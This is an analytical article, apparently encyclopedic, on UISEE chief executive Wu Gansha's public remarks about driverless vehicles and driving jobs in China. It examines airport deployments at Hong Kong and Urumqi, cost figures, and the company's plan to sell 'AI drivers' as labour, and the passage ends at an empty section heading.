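# Wu Gansha on AI, automation and jobs in China

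## Wu Gansha, UISEE and the automation of driving work

Wu Gansha (吴甘沙) is a Chinese computer engineer and executive who co-founded the driverless-vehicle company UISEE (驭势科技) in Beijing in 2016 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. UISEE makes an automated driving system that it calls an AI driver (AI司机), meant to run many kinds of vehicle in many settings. Its main customers are airports and factories. Since the company's early days, Wu has talked publicly about machines taking over driving, and in 2026 he described the AI driver as a new kind of labour. His view of the people who drive for a living is harder to establish, because most of his remarks reach the public through business news.

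Wu joined the American chip maker Intel in July 2000 and left in March 2016 as general manager of its Chinese research centre, Intel Labs China. He had also led Intel's long-term planning in big data. He and four co-founders set up UISEE on 3 February 2016, the month before he left. Two of the co-founders also came from Intel Labs China, where Zhou Xin had directed the big-data laboratory and Peng Jinzhan the robotics laboratory. Wu advises the Beijing municipal government and sits on the city's expert committee for road tests of autonomous vehicles, so he has a say in the public oversight of the technology he sells.

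UISEE designs tractors, buses and trucks, pays vehicle manufacturers to build them, and installs its own on-board computer and driving software. Its cloud software dispatches the vehicles and monitors their condition. The company is small, with 443 employees at the end of 2025 and revenue of 328.3 million yuan that year, about double the 2023 figure. It has run at a loss since it began. According to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, UISEE had 90.5% of the Greater China market for driverless commercial vehicles at airports in 2025, measured by revenue, but only 3.1% of the wider market covering all closed sites. Airports have only begun to adopt the technology. In Gasgoo's *L4 Autonomous Driving Starts to Do the Math*, a trade-press report from Urumqi airport in north-west China, Wu estimates that a low single-digit percentage of airport vehicles use automated driving.

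UISEE's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 20 May 2026, under the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies. The offering raised about HK$872 million, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised the company. Bamboo Works' *UISEE makes Hong Kong debut, powered by autonomous driving demand* reports that the shares opened at HK$56, below the offer price of HK$60.30. In its share allotment announcement, UISEE (2026) listed Wu's direct stake as 14.98%, worth about HK$1.47 billion at the offer price.

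Wu has a commercial interest in automating driving because UISEE earns its money from driverless vehicles. Nearly all of its revenue now comes from selling vehicles, kits and software. In UISEE's *全球發售* (2026), the Chinese-language prospectus for the listing, the company reports 7.4 million yuan from operation and maintenance services in 2025, about 2% of revenue, and expects this business to grow into an AI-driver subscription.

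### How a driving job goes

Engineers grade automated driving on a six-level scale. UISEE works mainly at Level 4, which Bamboo Works describes as the first fully autonomous level.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
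| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the machine signals |
| 4 | Drives within a defined area or set of conditions | Need not be ready to take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not be ready to take over |

The driving automation scale classifies vehicles by what they can do, so it is a poor guide to how many driving jobs remain. Vehicles up to Level 3 still have a person at the wheel, and a Level 4 vehicle may also have one until its owner trusts it.

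A baggage tractor is a low vehicle that pulls a train of carts between the terminal and an aircraft. Its driver answers calls to aircraft stands, hitches the carts, tows them, unhitches them and keeps the tractor fuelled. If an airport buys tractors with driver assistance, which brake on their own when someone steps in front, it may have fewer accidents, but it will still have as many drivers as before.

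Then the airport tries a tractor that drives itself under a safety operator, who stays in or near the vehicle to take control if it fails. For a while automation uses more labour than it saves. The operator costs about as much as the driver did, and someone must also pay engineers to map the apron, log faults and correct the software. Preparation can take years. Gasgoo reports that the first UISEE vehicles arrived at Urumqi in 2021, but the tractors entered commercial service on the core apron only in late 2024.

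Nearly all of the saving from an automated tractor comes when it no longer needs an operator on board, since a tractor that fails one day in a hundred still needs someone at hand. Wu makes a similar point about what customers will accept, saying that a system that scores 99 out of 100 is, in a sense, still a zero. UISEE claims that among its key customers one AI driver may replace 3.5 human drivers. A tractor that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, the equivalent of 3.5 drivers working 48 hours each. If UISEE reasoned this way, the ratio holds only for vehicles in constant use, and a tractor that works a single shift replaces roughly one person.

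Remote supervision reduces the labour saved by removing drivers. If one person supervises *k* vehicles, each vehicle still takes up 1/*k* of a person, so the share of driving labour saved is 1 − 1/*k*. The airport saves nothing with one vehicle per supervisor, 90% with ten, and 99% with a hundred. UISEE says it has more than 100 vehicles for each support specialist, which is impressive but less important than it sounds, because most of the saving comes at much lower ratios. Beyond those ratios, the airport spends more on the people who work around the tractor than on those who supervise it remotely.

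People still have to hitch the carts, plug in the charger and load the bags. Gasgoo observes that a driverless vehicle loses much of its economic value if it needs a large staff for these jobs, so automatic hitching, charging and loading have become part of the product's development. Automation also takes over some of the dispatcher's work. At Urumqi, the airport's system sends orders directly to the vehicles when a flight lands, and Wu counts the end of spoken instructions among the benefits.

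### The work that appears

Driverless fleets need workers that ordinary fleets do not. Remote supervisors deal with stopped vehicles. UISEE's maintenance standard at Urumqi requires a response within seconds, remote recovery within minutes and on-site rescue within ten minutes, which means keeping a crew near the apron. Technicians maintain sensors and computers that diesel tractors lack, and surveyors make the detailed maps. Test engineers investigate faults that may take a year to reproduce. Wu described problems left unsolved one winter that had to wait for the same weather the next.

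UISEE is trying to reduce these tasks too, so they should not be treated as a permanent source of jobs. It describes its latest software as less dependent on high-definition maps, which means less surveying. Wu says in Gasgoo that if 100,000 AI drivers worked at 10,000 sites and each site needed engineers for two months, the model "clearly cannot scale". He is aiming for a system that works out of the box.

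A tractor driver would qualify for few of the new jobs at UISEE. The company says in its prospectus that it plans to use the proceeds of the listing to hire 10 to 15 specialists for its driving software, several test and development engineers, and another 10 to 15 specialists for research centres abroad. It also plans to hire more than 80 people for business development overseas and about 20 in China. The research jobs require a master's degree or doctorate and at least three years' experience. The business jobs, which include customer service before and after a sale, require five years of business development experience. Customers may well create lower-level jobs in rescue and maintenance, but the hiring plan covers only UISEE's own staff.

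### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine now does the task. Machines can also raise demand for the work people still do by making another part of the job cheaper or faster, an effect economists often call complementarity. If driverless tractors let an airport handle more flights, it will need more loaders and mechanics, and these additional workers could outnumber the drivers who left.

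At Urumqi's airport, 52 driverless tractors carry more than 90% of the cargo and mail. At UISEE's ratio of 3.5 drivers per tractor, they do the work of 182 people, but 182 people did not necessarily lose their jobs. The airport may have moved drivers to other duties, left vacancies unfilled or needed more tractors anyway because traffic grew. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require the number of drivers before and after the change, the vacancies and the wages. Gasgoo reports distances and costs but none of these figures.

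The airport authority puts running costs at about 2.2 yuan a kilometre for a diesel tractor and 0.8 yuan for a driverless one. Gasgoo rightly warns that part of the gap is the difference between diesel and electricity, and that sensors, software and depreciation should also be counted. Over the 1.6 million kilometres that the tractors have covered, a gap of 1.4 yuan comes to about 2.2 million yuan, or some 12,000 yuan for each of 182 drivers, which is far less than a year's pay. Either the figures exclude wages, or the tractors replaced many fewer drivers than UISEE's ratio implies.

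Cheaper towing would probably not create much other work at the airport. Towing carts is a small part of what a flight costs, so airlines do not add flights when it gets cheaper. The effect would be stronger if a shortage of tractor drivers were delaying aircraft, since each driverless tractor would then let loaders and ground crews do more. It would fade as hitching and loading were automated, because there would be less human work for the tractors to complement.

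The labour-shortage argument is therefore important. According to this argument, automation fills posts for which workers are scarce or costly, so it takes few jobs from people who want them. In its prospectus, UISEE presents its technology as an answer to staff shortages and harsh working conditions, and Urumqi, with its bitter cold and sandstorms, fits that description. But the company also promotes its factory vehicles as a way to reduce labour costs. When a vehicle replaces a driver because the driver is well paid, rather than because nobody would take the job, someone does lose work.

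Wu compares an early driving system to a golden shovel, so expensive that its owner must dig in rich mines first. Gasgoo explains that driverless vehicles are not economical where labour is cheap and vehicles stand idle. This reasoning favours using them where drivers are expensive and hours are long, whether or not anyone wants the work. Regulation also favours closed sites. According to UISEE, outdoor driving on such sites in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore generally faces no regulatory restriction, while UISEE's customers must obtain approval to use public roads.

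The numbers are small so far. UISEE had deployed just over 1,400 Level 4 vehicles and kits by May 2026. If all of them were still in service and ran day and night, they would do the work of about 5,000 drivers.

### The record

Wu's statements survive in conference talks, interviews, company filings and profiles, though not always in his own words. Talks are the most direct source because Wu chose the subject, but he was usually addressing an industry audience and had a company to promote. In interviews, the reporter chooses the questions and which answers to quote, and English versions are also translated. The Urumqi report, a typical example, quotes Wu on reliability, deployment and a possible annual fee of $10,000 for each AI driver. Its only question about staffing comes from the reporter and concerns costs, asking how many people it takes to maintain the vehicles.

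Filings are more exact but less personal. The prospectus has audited revenue and a detailed plan for the money, but its "we" refers to the company. The ratio of 3.5 drivers, for instance, is UISEE's claim and not a remark by Wu, although he is responsible for it as chairman. Profiles are weaker evidence still. MWC Barcelona's *UISEE TECHNOLOGIES(BEIJING) Co.,LTD*, an exhibitor's entry on a trade-fair site, dates the start of daily operation without safety operators at airports and factories to 2019. The entry is promotional and does not give the number of vehicles or of operators withdrawn.

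Almost all of this material is about business, and it mentions jobs in passing, as a cost to employers or a shortage of workers. Where Wu does not mention what happens to drivers, the most likely reason is often that nobody asked him.

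## The early talks, up to 2018: what driverless transport would change

In December 2016, ten months after founding UISEE, Wu spoke at the China Big Data Technology Conference in Beijing. Most of the talk is technical, but he opened with an argument about why taxis were still expensive, describing the driver as a cost that the internet had not reduced. The events site Huodongjia published a transcript.

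### The driver as a production cost

Wu asked whether ride-hailing apps could solve city traffic problems. In Wu's account, the internet had made it easy to find a car by connecting people who lacked information about each other. It had also cut transaction costs, meaning the money and time people spend arranging a deal, and reached scattered customers, though what suited each of them did not always suit the city. Hundreds of thousands of cars that used to stay off the road were now carrying passengers, which made rush hour worse. Wu thought big data could undo some of that damage by getting passengers to share rides.

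He saw no such remedy for production costs. A taxi ride takes a car, fuel and a driver, and an app makes none of them cheaper. Chinese internet companies joked that the wool comes from the pig and the dog pays for it, meaning that someone other than the user pays for a service. Wu replied that mutton certainly comes from sheep. He said that hailing a car had become more expensive and that the cost of the driver would not change much. In his view, only AI could lower these costs, because it in essence merges the means of production with labour.

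"Means of production" (生产资料) and "labour" (劳动力) are terms from Marxist economics, familiar to anyone who went to school in China. In a taxi, the car and its fuel are means of production and the driver supplies the labour. A self-driving car combines the two in a single thing that somebody owns. The part of the fare that used to pay the driver goes to the car's owner or the software supplier, or back to the passenger as a lower price. Wu did not say which. He also did not say that drivers would lose their jobs, though his argument seems to require that some would.

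Yang Ming, an expert on unmanned vehicles at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was blunter, telling Sixth Tone (2020) that "the goal of robotaxis is to eliminate the need for human drivers", since that was how companies would cut costs and make profits. Yang added that no company could do it yet.

Wu also said in the talk that a driverless car must never come with a person to look after it, and he described UISEE vehicles that find a wireless charging bay and charge themselves. He complained about the cost of labelling the images that train the software, at a few tenths of a yuan for each car in a picture. His solution was to have a program label the images first and people correct only its mistakes. So from the first year he was looking to save labour in the new jobs that automation creates, as well as in driving.

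A driverless car saves a wage but needs expensive sensors, which weakens the cost argument. Wu was open about their price. The best lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, cost about 700,000 yuan, and UISEE's test car used a simpler one at roughly a tenth of that. Wu cited a leading manufacturer's promise to bring the price of the best units below $500 if it received a million orders. Costs were slow to come down. In 2020 a driverless taxi still cost about $100,000 more than an ordinary one, according to an estimate from the think tank China EV100 cited by Sixth Tone, so a taxi company would have done better to keep its drivers.

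### Traffic, parking and land

Wu also said that congestion leads to road rage and accidents, which cause more congestion, and that the wasted fuel adds to the smog. He said a car stands idle 96% of the time and needs two parking spaces. In many large cities, he said, parking takes up more than 15% of the land, so many young people can live only in distant suburbs and lose hours to commuting. They are the clearest beneficiaries in the talk. Wu cited a foreign estimate that drivers looking for a space account for 30–35% of all the distance cars travel. This looks far too high, since estimates of that size usually refer to traffic in crowded city centres.

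Wu said driverless cars would travel in close formation, use the road better and crash less. Driverless taxis would need far fewer parking spaces, and smaller ones, because nobody would have to open a door to get out. He predicted that within 10 to 15 years cars would no longer look like cars. A car with a coffee machine inside would become a mobile Starbucks, and one with a big screen would become a cinema. He expected every industry connected with transport to be "redefined", and listed taxis, parking, office buildings, services and logistics, but said nothing more specific about the future of the taxi trade.

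Wu's complaint about ride-hailing weakens his proposal for reducing congestion. If easier hailing put hundreds of thousands of extra cars on the road, cheaper rides would probably add more, and driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers. Closer spacing and shared rides might offset the extra traffic, but Wu did not estimate how much either would help.

He hoped UISEE would be the first company in China to bring both driver assistance and driverless vehicles to market within two to three years, by the end of 2019. As evidence of demand, he cited a survey by the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group in which 88% of city policymakers hoped to see commercial driverless vehicles in cities within ten years.

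In the technical part of the talk, Wu described problems that gave good reason to expect delay. The twenty best image-recognition systems reached only 90–91% accuracy. In May 2016 a Tesla driver had died when the car's sensors missed a truck crossing its path. Citing the research organisation RAND, Wu said it would take ten billion miles of driving to prove that automated cars were safer than human drivers.

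### Why closed sites came first

By June 2017 Wu planned to sell such an imperfect technology first for places where little unexpected could happen. He told Liu (2017), in *UISEE Finds a Shortcut for Driverless Cars*, written for China's Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, that the AI of the day performed perfectly on what it had learned but could not reason from one case to another. Something new might turn up at any moment on an open street, whereas UISEE could test all the possible conditions on a fixed site in advance. Low speed also helped, because a slow vehicle that hits something can stop before it does more damage.

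He also said that driverless cars needed special road signs, charging stations and wireless coverage, and that even Beijing had patches of weak 4G signal. A company could wait, as Google was doing, or accept these limits and start selling soon.

All of these reasons are technical. Wu chose closed sites because the software could cope with them. He did not tell Liu that airports were short of drivers or that their drivers were expensive, and the labour-shortage argument does not appear in the 2016 talk either. That argument came later and is prominent in UISEE's 2026 prospectus.

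UISEE later became known for baggage tractors, but its first products were shuttles and sightseeing buses, which it had tested at Guangzhou's airport, and small vehicles to carry people the last few kilometres from a metro station to their homes. Wu planned trial operations for the second half of 2017 and thought mass production might begin in 2018. He had not decided whether to sell the vehicles or rent them out with maintenance included. Driverless sightseeing buses would replace drivers, but the small vehicles might only replace a walk home from the metro and so threaten no one's job.

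When Liu asked about the future, Wu said that traffic jams would disappear if driverless vehicles provided half of all transport. He cited a McKinsey estimate that road deaths could fall by 90%, which would save millions of dollars in medical bills. He also said that driverless cars would save drivers' time and that new businesses could grow out of it. He was evidently thinking of car owners, who could watch a film on the way to work. Taxi drivers are paid for their time at the wheel, so they would lose that income if the car drove itself.

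Liu asks in the introduction what driverless cars will do to employment, but none of the published questions returns to the subject. Two years earlier, the business school had already published *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?* (Tian and Mahajan, 2015), an interview with the American writer Martin Ford about mass unemployment.

There are no other known remarks by Wu on jobs or robots from 2014 to 2018. The talk and the interview discuss social benefits mainly in terms of traffic, land and safety, and neither mentions unemployment, retraining or inequality. This omission may have been normal for a Chinese technology founder. In DigiChina's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*, Zhou Shuopeng, whose company sells robotics courses and equipment, claims that the fear of losing jobs to industrial robots "doesn't exist in China", though DigiChina adds that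 some people there do worry about it.

### Beijing in 2026

Wu once imagined that by 2026 Beijing would have only one million private cars, alongside two million driverless taxis on call around the clock. Software would dispatch the taxis so well that congestion ended, and the city would turn its empty parking spaces into public green space. The idea survives only as a paraphrase in Tian Zhe's profile of Wu and his company, UISEE, published by the technology news site Leiphone in June 2026. Tian gives no date or occasion for it, so it may have been a daydream more than a forecast, though it closely matches the concerns of Wu's 2016 talk.

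Taxi drivers do not appear in Wu's picture, but hardly anyone could have gone on driving a taxi for a living in the Beijing he described. The city has about 22 million people, so two million taxis would mean one for every 11 residents. In Wuhan, Marketplace (2024), an American radio programme, reported tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hailing cars for 13.8 million people, or fewer than one for every 138. Wu's Beijing would have had more than ten times as many taxis per person, with no drivers' wages to pay.

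Even so, far fewer than two million people would have lost their work. At the ratio UISEE now claims, 3.5 human drivers for each AI driver, the fleet could do the work of seven million people, as many as all the ride-hailing drivers in China in 2024, according to Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers*. But Beijing could never use so much driving, because two million taxis running day and night would provide more than two hours of travel a day for every resident. A fleet of that size makes sense only for rush hour, and most of it would have to park for the rest of the day, leaving less room for the green space.

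Most of the driving these taxis took over would have been unpaid, done by people in their own cars. If Beijing resembles Wuhan, tens or low hundreds of thousands of paid drivers would have lost their work. Few of them could have moved into looking after the new fleet. At one support specialist for every 100 vehicles, a ratio UISEE says it has already passed, two million taxis would need at most 20,000 specialists.

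Very little of this has happened. Beijing's demonstration zone for automated driving has just over 1,500 vehicles, including delivery vans, sweepers and patrol vehicles as well as robotaxis, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Even if all of them were taxis, they would be less than 0.1% of the fleet Wu imagined. Passengers do ride in the zone with nobody in the driver's seat, but some companies are only starting to offer this. Monika (2026), in *DiDi begins driverless passenger-carrying trials with Robotaxi R2 in Beijing, Guangzhou*, reports that the ride-hailing company DiDi began carrying passengers in the zone without a driver around the end of August.

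The rest of the country would not fill the gap. China has issued just over 20,000 test and demonstration licences for automated vehicles of every kind, according to Internet Info Agency's *L2 ADAS Penetration in Beijing New Cars Hits 77.5% in H1 2026* (2026). Pony.ai, one of the larger robotaxi companies, set a target of just over 3,000 vehicles for 2026, China Services Info reports.

Private cars have not given way either. Beijing had more than 1.3 million new-energy vehicles, mostly electric, by January 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That figure includes buses and taxis but excludes ordinary petrol cars. According to the same agency, the city is issuing 180,000 new passenger-car plates in 2026 and adding 20,000 parking spaces in the central districts rather than planting grass on existing ones.

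Others made similar predictions. In the World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016), Kalanick predicts that mass car ownership will soon be a thing of the past. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in September 2016 that driverless cars would reach the market by 2021. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counts more than 20 cities worldwide with a commercial robotaxi service, but these services have grown much more slowly than the forecasters expected.

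The more modest half of Wu's plan fared better. Internet Info Agency reports that both of Beijing's airports and several of its tourist sites now run regular automated shuttles, the kinds of places Wu recommended in 2016 and 2017. He became more cautious about open roads. In 2022 he told a Beijing forum that he expected Level 3 driving, with a person still at the wheel, in some traffic conditions by 2025, according to China Daily (2022).

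### Kai-Fu Lee's answer to a driver

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor in AI companies who used to run Google's business in China, addressed drivers' jobs directly in February 2018. His MIT Technology Review essay, *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won't destroy jobs* (2018), begins in an Uber on the way to an AI conference at MIT. This was probably the November 2017 meeting described in Klein's *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear* (2017), where speakers debated driverless cars and the growing wealth gap. The driver asked how long his job would last. Lee said 15 to 20 years, and the driver was relieved because he expected to have retired by then. Lee writes that he would have had to tell a driver in China about ten years, or 15 with luck.

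Lee also expected inequality to widen and social discontent to follow. He believed that AI and robots would do half of all job tasks better than people at almost no cost. Companies might redeploy some workers, but he thought that would only delay job losses. Earlier technologies had created new jobs, but he considered it dangerous to assume that AI would do the same. He believed a universal basic income would not restore people's dignity or their feeling of being useful. He wanted society to identify the jobs that AI cannot do, train people for them and reinvent education.

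Lee's dates rest on weak evidence. He expects Chinese drivers to lose their jobs sooner because China has many young AI engineers, enormous amounts of data, inventive companies and a supportive government. These advantages might bring the technology to China early, but whether a taxi company buys it depends on drivers' wages, which Lee does not discuss. Cheap labour gives Chinese employers less reason to hurry than American ones. Lee's ten-year forecast ends in 2028 and his fifteen-year forecast in 2033, so it is too early to say that he was wrong, but the earlier date looks very unlikely because millions of people were still driving for ride-hailing companies in 2024.

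Lee's harshest criticism is of AI companies that deny any downside, which he calls "unbelievably selfish". The charge does not quite fit Wu, who had openly told a conference audience that AI would deal with the cost of the driver. But unlike Lee, who also made his living from AI, Wu had not gone on to discuss what would happen to the driver.

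## From removing safety operators to selling "new labour", 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Hong Kong International Airport told UISEE that driverless vehicles would lower the airport's costs only if they ran with nobody on board. The two had worked together for two years. UISEE was also trying robotaxis, driverless minibuses, delivery vehicles and a car of its own, and it could not meet the airport's demand while paying for all of these. According to Tian in the Leiphone profile, the company dropped some of its other projects and put all its resources into Hong Kong.

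### Hong Kong: removing the safety operator

To show that it was serious, UISEE first ran one driverless vehicle without any carts at three or four in the morning, when the airport had least traffic, while an airport manager followed the whole run. Tian admits that this did not prove UISEE could operate a driverless fleet, but the airport agreed to give it more time. UISEE then began a campaign it called Operation Dungeon (地牢行动). In each round, about forty developers and testers worked in three shifts, testing by day and rewriting the software by night, until the safety operators could leave the vehicles.

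Employing forty people in shifts to save the wages of a few operators makes sense only if the software can then work elsewhere, as UISEE's did. Wu says customers in Singapore and the Middle East later asked for much the same standards and procedures as Hong Kong. *AI司机能否成为“新劳动力”* (2026), from the financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社), reports that by August 2026 UISEE's vehicles were in commercial service without safety operators at 21 airports, 17 of them in China.

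The airport's stated reason was cost. 21st Century Business Herald's *无人驾驶先在机场上班了* (2026) gives another reason, a shortage of workers. Ground staff work shifts in summer heat and winter cold, and Hong Kong's airport brings in drivers from Zhuhai, a mainland city across the Pearl River estuary. This explanation is the reporter's, not Wu's.

The Hong Kong airport example only partly supports the labour-shortage argument. If the airport could not find enough drivers in Hong Kong, few of the city's residents stood to lose work. But drivers from Zhuhai were willing to take the jobs, and driverless tractors compete with them directly.

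### Urumqi: a saving without the wages

UISEE began large-scale driverless operation at Urumqi airport in April 2025, according to Chedongxi's *国仁对话驭势科技吴甘沙* (2026), in which the editor of a Chinese car-technology site and other journalists interviewed Wu at a UISEE event at the airport. CNFOL's *天山国际机场160万公里极寒场景规模化稳定运营* (2026) dates the event to 13 August 2026. The 52 tractors move most of the airport's cargo and mail, and 20 driverless buses take staff, crew and passengers between 13 stops.

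The airport's reported fall in running costs, from about 2.2 yuan a kilometre to 0.8 yuan, probably has little to do with drivers' wages. Ge's (2026) report for the business news outlet Yicai, *驭势科技CEO谈机场无人驾驶*, calls the first figure an operating cost (运营成本) and the second a driving cost (行驶成本), so they may not cover the same things.

The distances also suggest that the 2.2 yuan excludes wages. The fleet covered 1.6 million kilometres in roughly 500 days, or 3,200 kilometres a day. If all 52 tractors were running throughout, each averaged about 62 kilometres a day. At 2.2 yuan a kilometre, a diesel tractor covering that distance would cost about 4,000 yuan a month, which would have to cover fuel, repairs and all its drivers' wages. If UISEE added its tractors gradually, each one drove further, but even doubling the distance raises the total only to about 8,000 yuan. The several drivers needed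 to keep a tractor on call day and night would almost certainly cost more than that.

An electric tractor with a human driver would therefore have achieved much of the reported saving. The saving in wages is additional and may well be larger, but the airport's figures don't show its size.

The tractors also seem to spend much of the day standing still. At 15 kilometres an hour, 62 kilometres takes about four hours. Ge reports that the fleet handles up to 800 carts on its busiest days, about 15 for each tractor, and a tractor pulls several at once. UISEE's claim that one AI driver may replace 3.5 people depends on much heavier use than this, unless the airport used to keep drivers on duty through the night for a few flights. That is possible, since aircraft arrive at all hours and somebody has to be there.

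It is unclear what happened to the people who used to drive at Urumqi. The head of the airport group's ground-handling company told Ge that aviation faced high labour costs, extreme weather and heavy safety pressure, but did not mention unfilled posts. Sina Finance's *单机场自动驾驶运营里程突破160万公里* (2026), a short wire item, credits the vehicles with better working conditions for front-line staff. Conditions have certainly improved for anyone who moved from an open apron at minus 25 degrees to an indoor job, but not for anyone who had to leave. Neither report gives the number of drivers before or after automation, and Chedongxi and Cailianshe do not mention the former drivers either.

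### "Expensive and scarce"

Wu makes the labour-shortage argument mainly about other countries. He told Cailianshe that UISEE could grow by automating more vehicles in the places it already serves, moving into larger settings, and finding overseas markets where people are "expensive and scarce" (人贵、人缺). In Chedongxi's account these markets are "rich mines", which fits Wu's description of costly early technology as a golden shovel.

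In this phrase, Wu treats high wages and labour shortages as a single business opportunity, which they are for UISEE. But a union, a legal minimum wage or a high cost of living can raise wages even where the employer has enough drivers.

Most of UISEE's customers are not in such markets yet. Mainland China and Hong Kong provided 99.0% of its revenue in 2025, according to its prospectus. Wu attributes the company's relatively high gross margin to overseas business. The remaining 1% of revenue could hardly explain that margin, so he was probably counting Hong Kong as overseas.

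Lu Yuan's column *硅谷观察｜AI"人的平替"生意* (2026) shows why a company selling automated labour would look abroad. An entrepreneur who supplies software agents to firms in the Middle East compares a well-educated Nigerian office worker, paid about $100 a month, with the $70 of computing needed to do the same work. The $30 difference does not cover installation, maintenance and the risk of failure, so the entrepreneur turns the business down. Lu concludes that replacing people to save wages pays in the United States and the Gulf states but not yet in China, where capable staff are plentiful and cheap. The column is about office work, and a driverless tractor has different costs, but the wages it saves must also cover them.

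Lu also describes the Gulf states as eager to replace foreign workers with technology, and reports that one overseas bank used agents to cut the cost of about 200 posts held by foreigners. UISEE's vehicles operate at Hamad airport in Qatar. If drivers there are "scarce" in the sense that few citizens want the job, automation will still take work from people who depend on it, mostly migrants, just as it would from the drivers from Zhuhai in Hong Kong.

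Wu said in June 2025 that "the result of globalization is localization" and promised that UISEE would solve problems together with local industry in the places it enters (Wang and Yuan, 2025, *UISEE CEO bullish on China's autonomous driving*). In the quoted remarks, the promise covers companies but not their employees.

Han Xu, who runs the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, has gone further. Zhaoxi and Shi, in *对话文远知行创始人兼CEO韩旭*, report that Han chose to enter Japan and Europe first, where labour is short, so that robotaxis would not take away people's livelihoods. This is the interviewers' summary of his reasoning, and the choice also makes commercial sense, since countries short of drivers tend to pay more for a ride. Still, Han treats the loss of drivers' livelihoods as a reason to prefer one market over another, while Wu arrives at similar markets for commercial reasons.

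According to Chedongxi, Wu expects driving to be automated first at airports, factories and industrial parks. Buses, ports, city deliveries and street cleaning follow in the next three to five years, and robotaxis and long-distance trucking come later. This order has little to do with labour shortages. Cailianshe adds vehicles for mines, chemical plants and power grids to the first group, and says that UISEE is developing a heavy truck that will start in ports and on fixed routes before moving to long-distance freight.

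This is the same progression from closed sites to open roads that Wu recommended in 2017, and it follows the difficulty of the driving. An order based on labour shortages would begin with the jobs that employers find hardest to fill. The easiest driving and the hardest jobs to fill may coincide at an airport with a harsh climate, but this is less likely later in Wu's sequence, because it ends in some of the largest driving occupations. Ride-hailing in China already has millions of drivers, so it would be hard to claim a shortage there.

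### The AI driver as labour

According to Tian, UISEE has used the name "AI driver" since its first business plan in 2016. Wu described it differently at the Urumqi event. Chedongxi reported him as saying that an AI driver is essentially a new kind of labour (新劳动力) rather than a product, and that it would become the most important export of a fourth stage in China's globalisation. In the first three stages, the country exported clothes and shoes, then electronics, then electric vehicles.

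Wu also used the word for labour, 劳动力, in his 2016 talk, where he described a self-driving taxi as a car that no longer needed a separate worker. By 2026, UISEE was selling "new labour" to customers who own the vehicles.

Calling a machine labour may also help to sell it. Customers compare a tractor's price with those of other tractors, but they compare the price of labour with their own wage bill, which is usually much larger. Wu wants to charge in a way that suits the comparison with wages. He told Cailianshe that once UISEE has fitted a vehicle and the partners have certified it, a subscription can begin, charged per AI driver, by distance or by time.

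The choice between these fees determines who pays for idle hours. With a fixed annual fee for each AI driver, the customer pays even when the vehicle stands still, much as it would pay a salaried employee between flights. If the fee depends on distance or time used, UISEE bears the risk of idle time and earns little from a quiet airport. The difference is significant for both sides because the Urumqi tractors cover so few kilometres in a day.

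Chedongxi also reports that Wu hopes his company will have one million AI drivers within five to ten years and become the world's largest labour-dispatch company. The article doesn't quote him directly, so the wording may be the reporter's. Cailianshe's report three days later mentions the million AI drivers but not the comparison with labour dispatch.

In labour dispatch (劳务派遣), an agency employs workers and supplies them to other firms for a fee. Under the Labour Contract Law of 2008, the worker's contract is with the agency and names the firm, the post and the length of the assignment. The law generally reserves dispatch for temporary, auxiliary or substitute posts. *工廠外的「討價還價」* (Zhu Jianghuafeng 朱江華峰, 2024) sets out these rules and describes how recruitment works in practice around factories in four Chinese cities. In fieldwork between 2018 and 2023, Zhu found that agencies manipulate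 pay and make money from steady turnover, and that the system increasingly treats people as commodities.

The comparison describes UISEE's business fairly accurately. The customer would get driving done without employing the driver, and could add or drop AI drivers as its needs changed. But a dispatch agency passes most of what it collects on to workers as wages, while UISEE would keep what remained of the fee after its own costs. Wu also doesn't intend the posts to be temporary, since the plan depends on customers renewing every year. According to Chedongxi, he considers the customer's trust that the machine will drive safely the hardest thing to turn into a commodity.

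### One million AI drivers

Wu's revenue target is $10 billion a year, from one million AI drivers each bringing in $10,000, and he expects ample profits. He did not say how many people would otherwise do the driving.

How many people's work a million AI drivers could do depends on how many hours the vehicles run. They would do the work of 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks if they ran nonstop, and of one million if each ran 40 hours a week. These figures are arithmetic, not estimates by Wu or UISEE. They measure the amount of driving work, not the number of people dismissed, because some of the driving would be new and some would be in vacant posts.

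| Hours driven a week | Full-time jobs covered by one million AI drivers | Fee for each job covered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 million | $10,000 a year |
| 80 | 2 million | $5,000 a year |
| 168 | 4.2 million | about $2,400 a year |

The hours matter because they affect the fee for each job. At $2,400 a year, an AI driver would undercut human drivers in most places, including China. At $10,000 (about 70,000 yuan), it would struggle wherever a driver costs less than that, because the customer still has to buy and maintain the vehicle. Wu therefore needs either vehicles that rarely stop or countries with high wages, and "expensive and scarce" describes the high-wage countries.

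The full fee would be hard to charge at Urumqi airport. A tractor there averages 62 kilometres a day, or about 22,500 a year, so an annual fee of $10,000 works out at about 3 yuan a kilometre. That is more than the reported cost of running a diesel tractor, and nearly four times the 0.8 yuan reported for a driverless one. The subscription could still pay for itself if the airport's figures leave out wages, as they appear to, and each tractor eliminates at least one well-paid job. If the figures include wages, keeping the diesel tractors would cost the airport less.

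To reach one million vehicles and kits, UISEE would have to multiply its May 2026 total of about 1,400 by more than 700. That would mean almost quadrupling its fleet every year for five years, or nearly doubling it every year for ten, whereas its revenue took two years to double.

UISEE has barely begun to sell the subscription. It hopes to turn its maintenance services into one, but still negotiates them case by case. Revenue from these services grew from 1.1 million yuan in 2023 to 7.4 million in 2025. Such small sums make it doubtful that UISEE had already turned to selling subscriptions after the funding crisis of 2020, as Tian implies.

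### Learning to get on with carmakers

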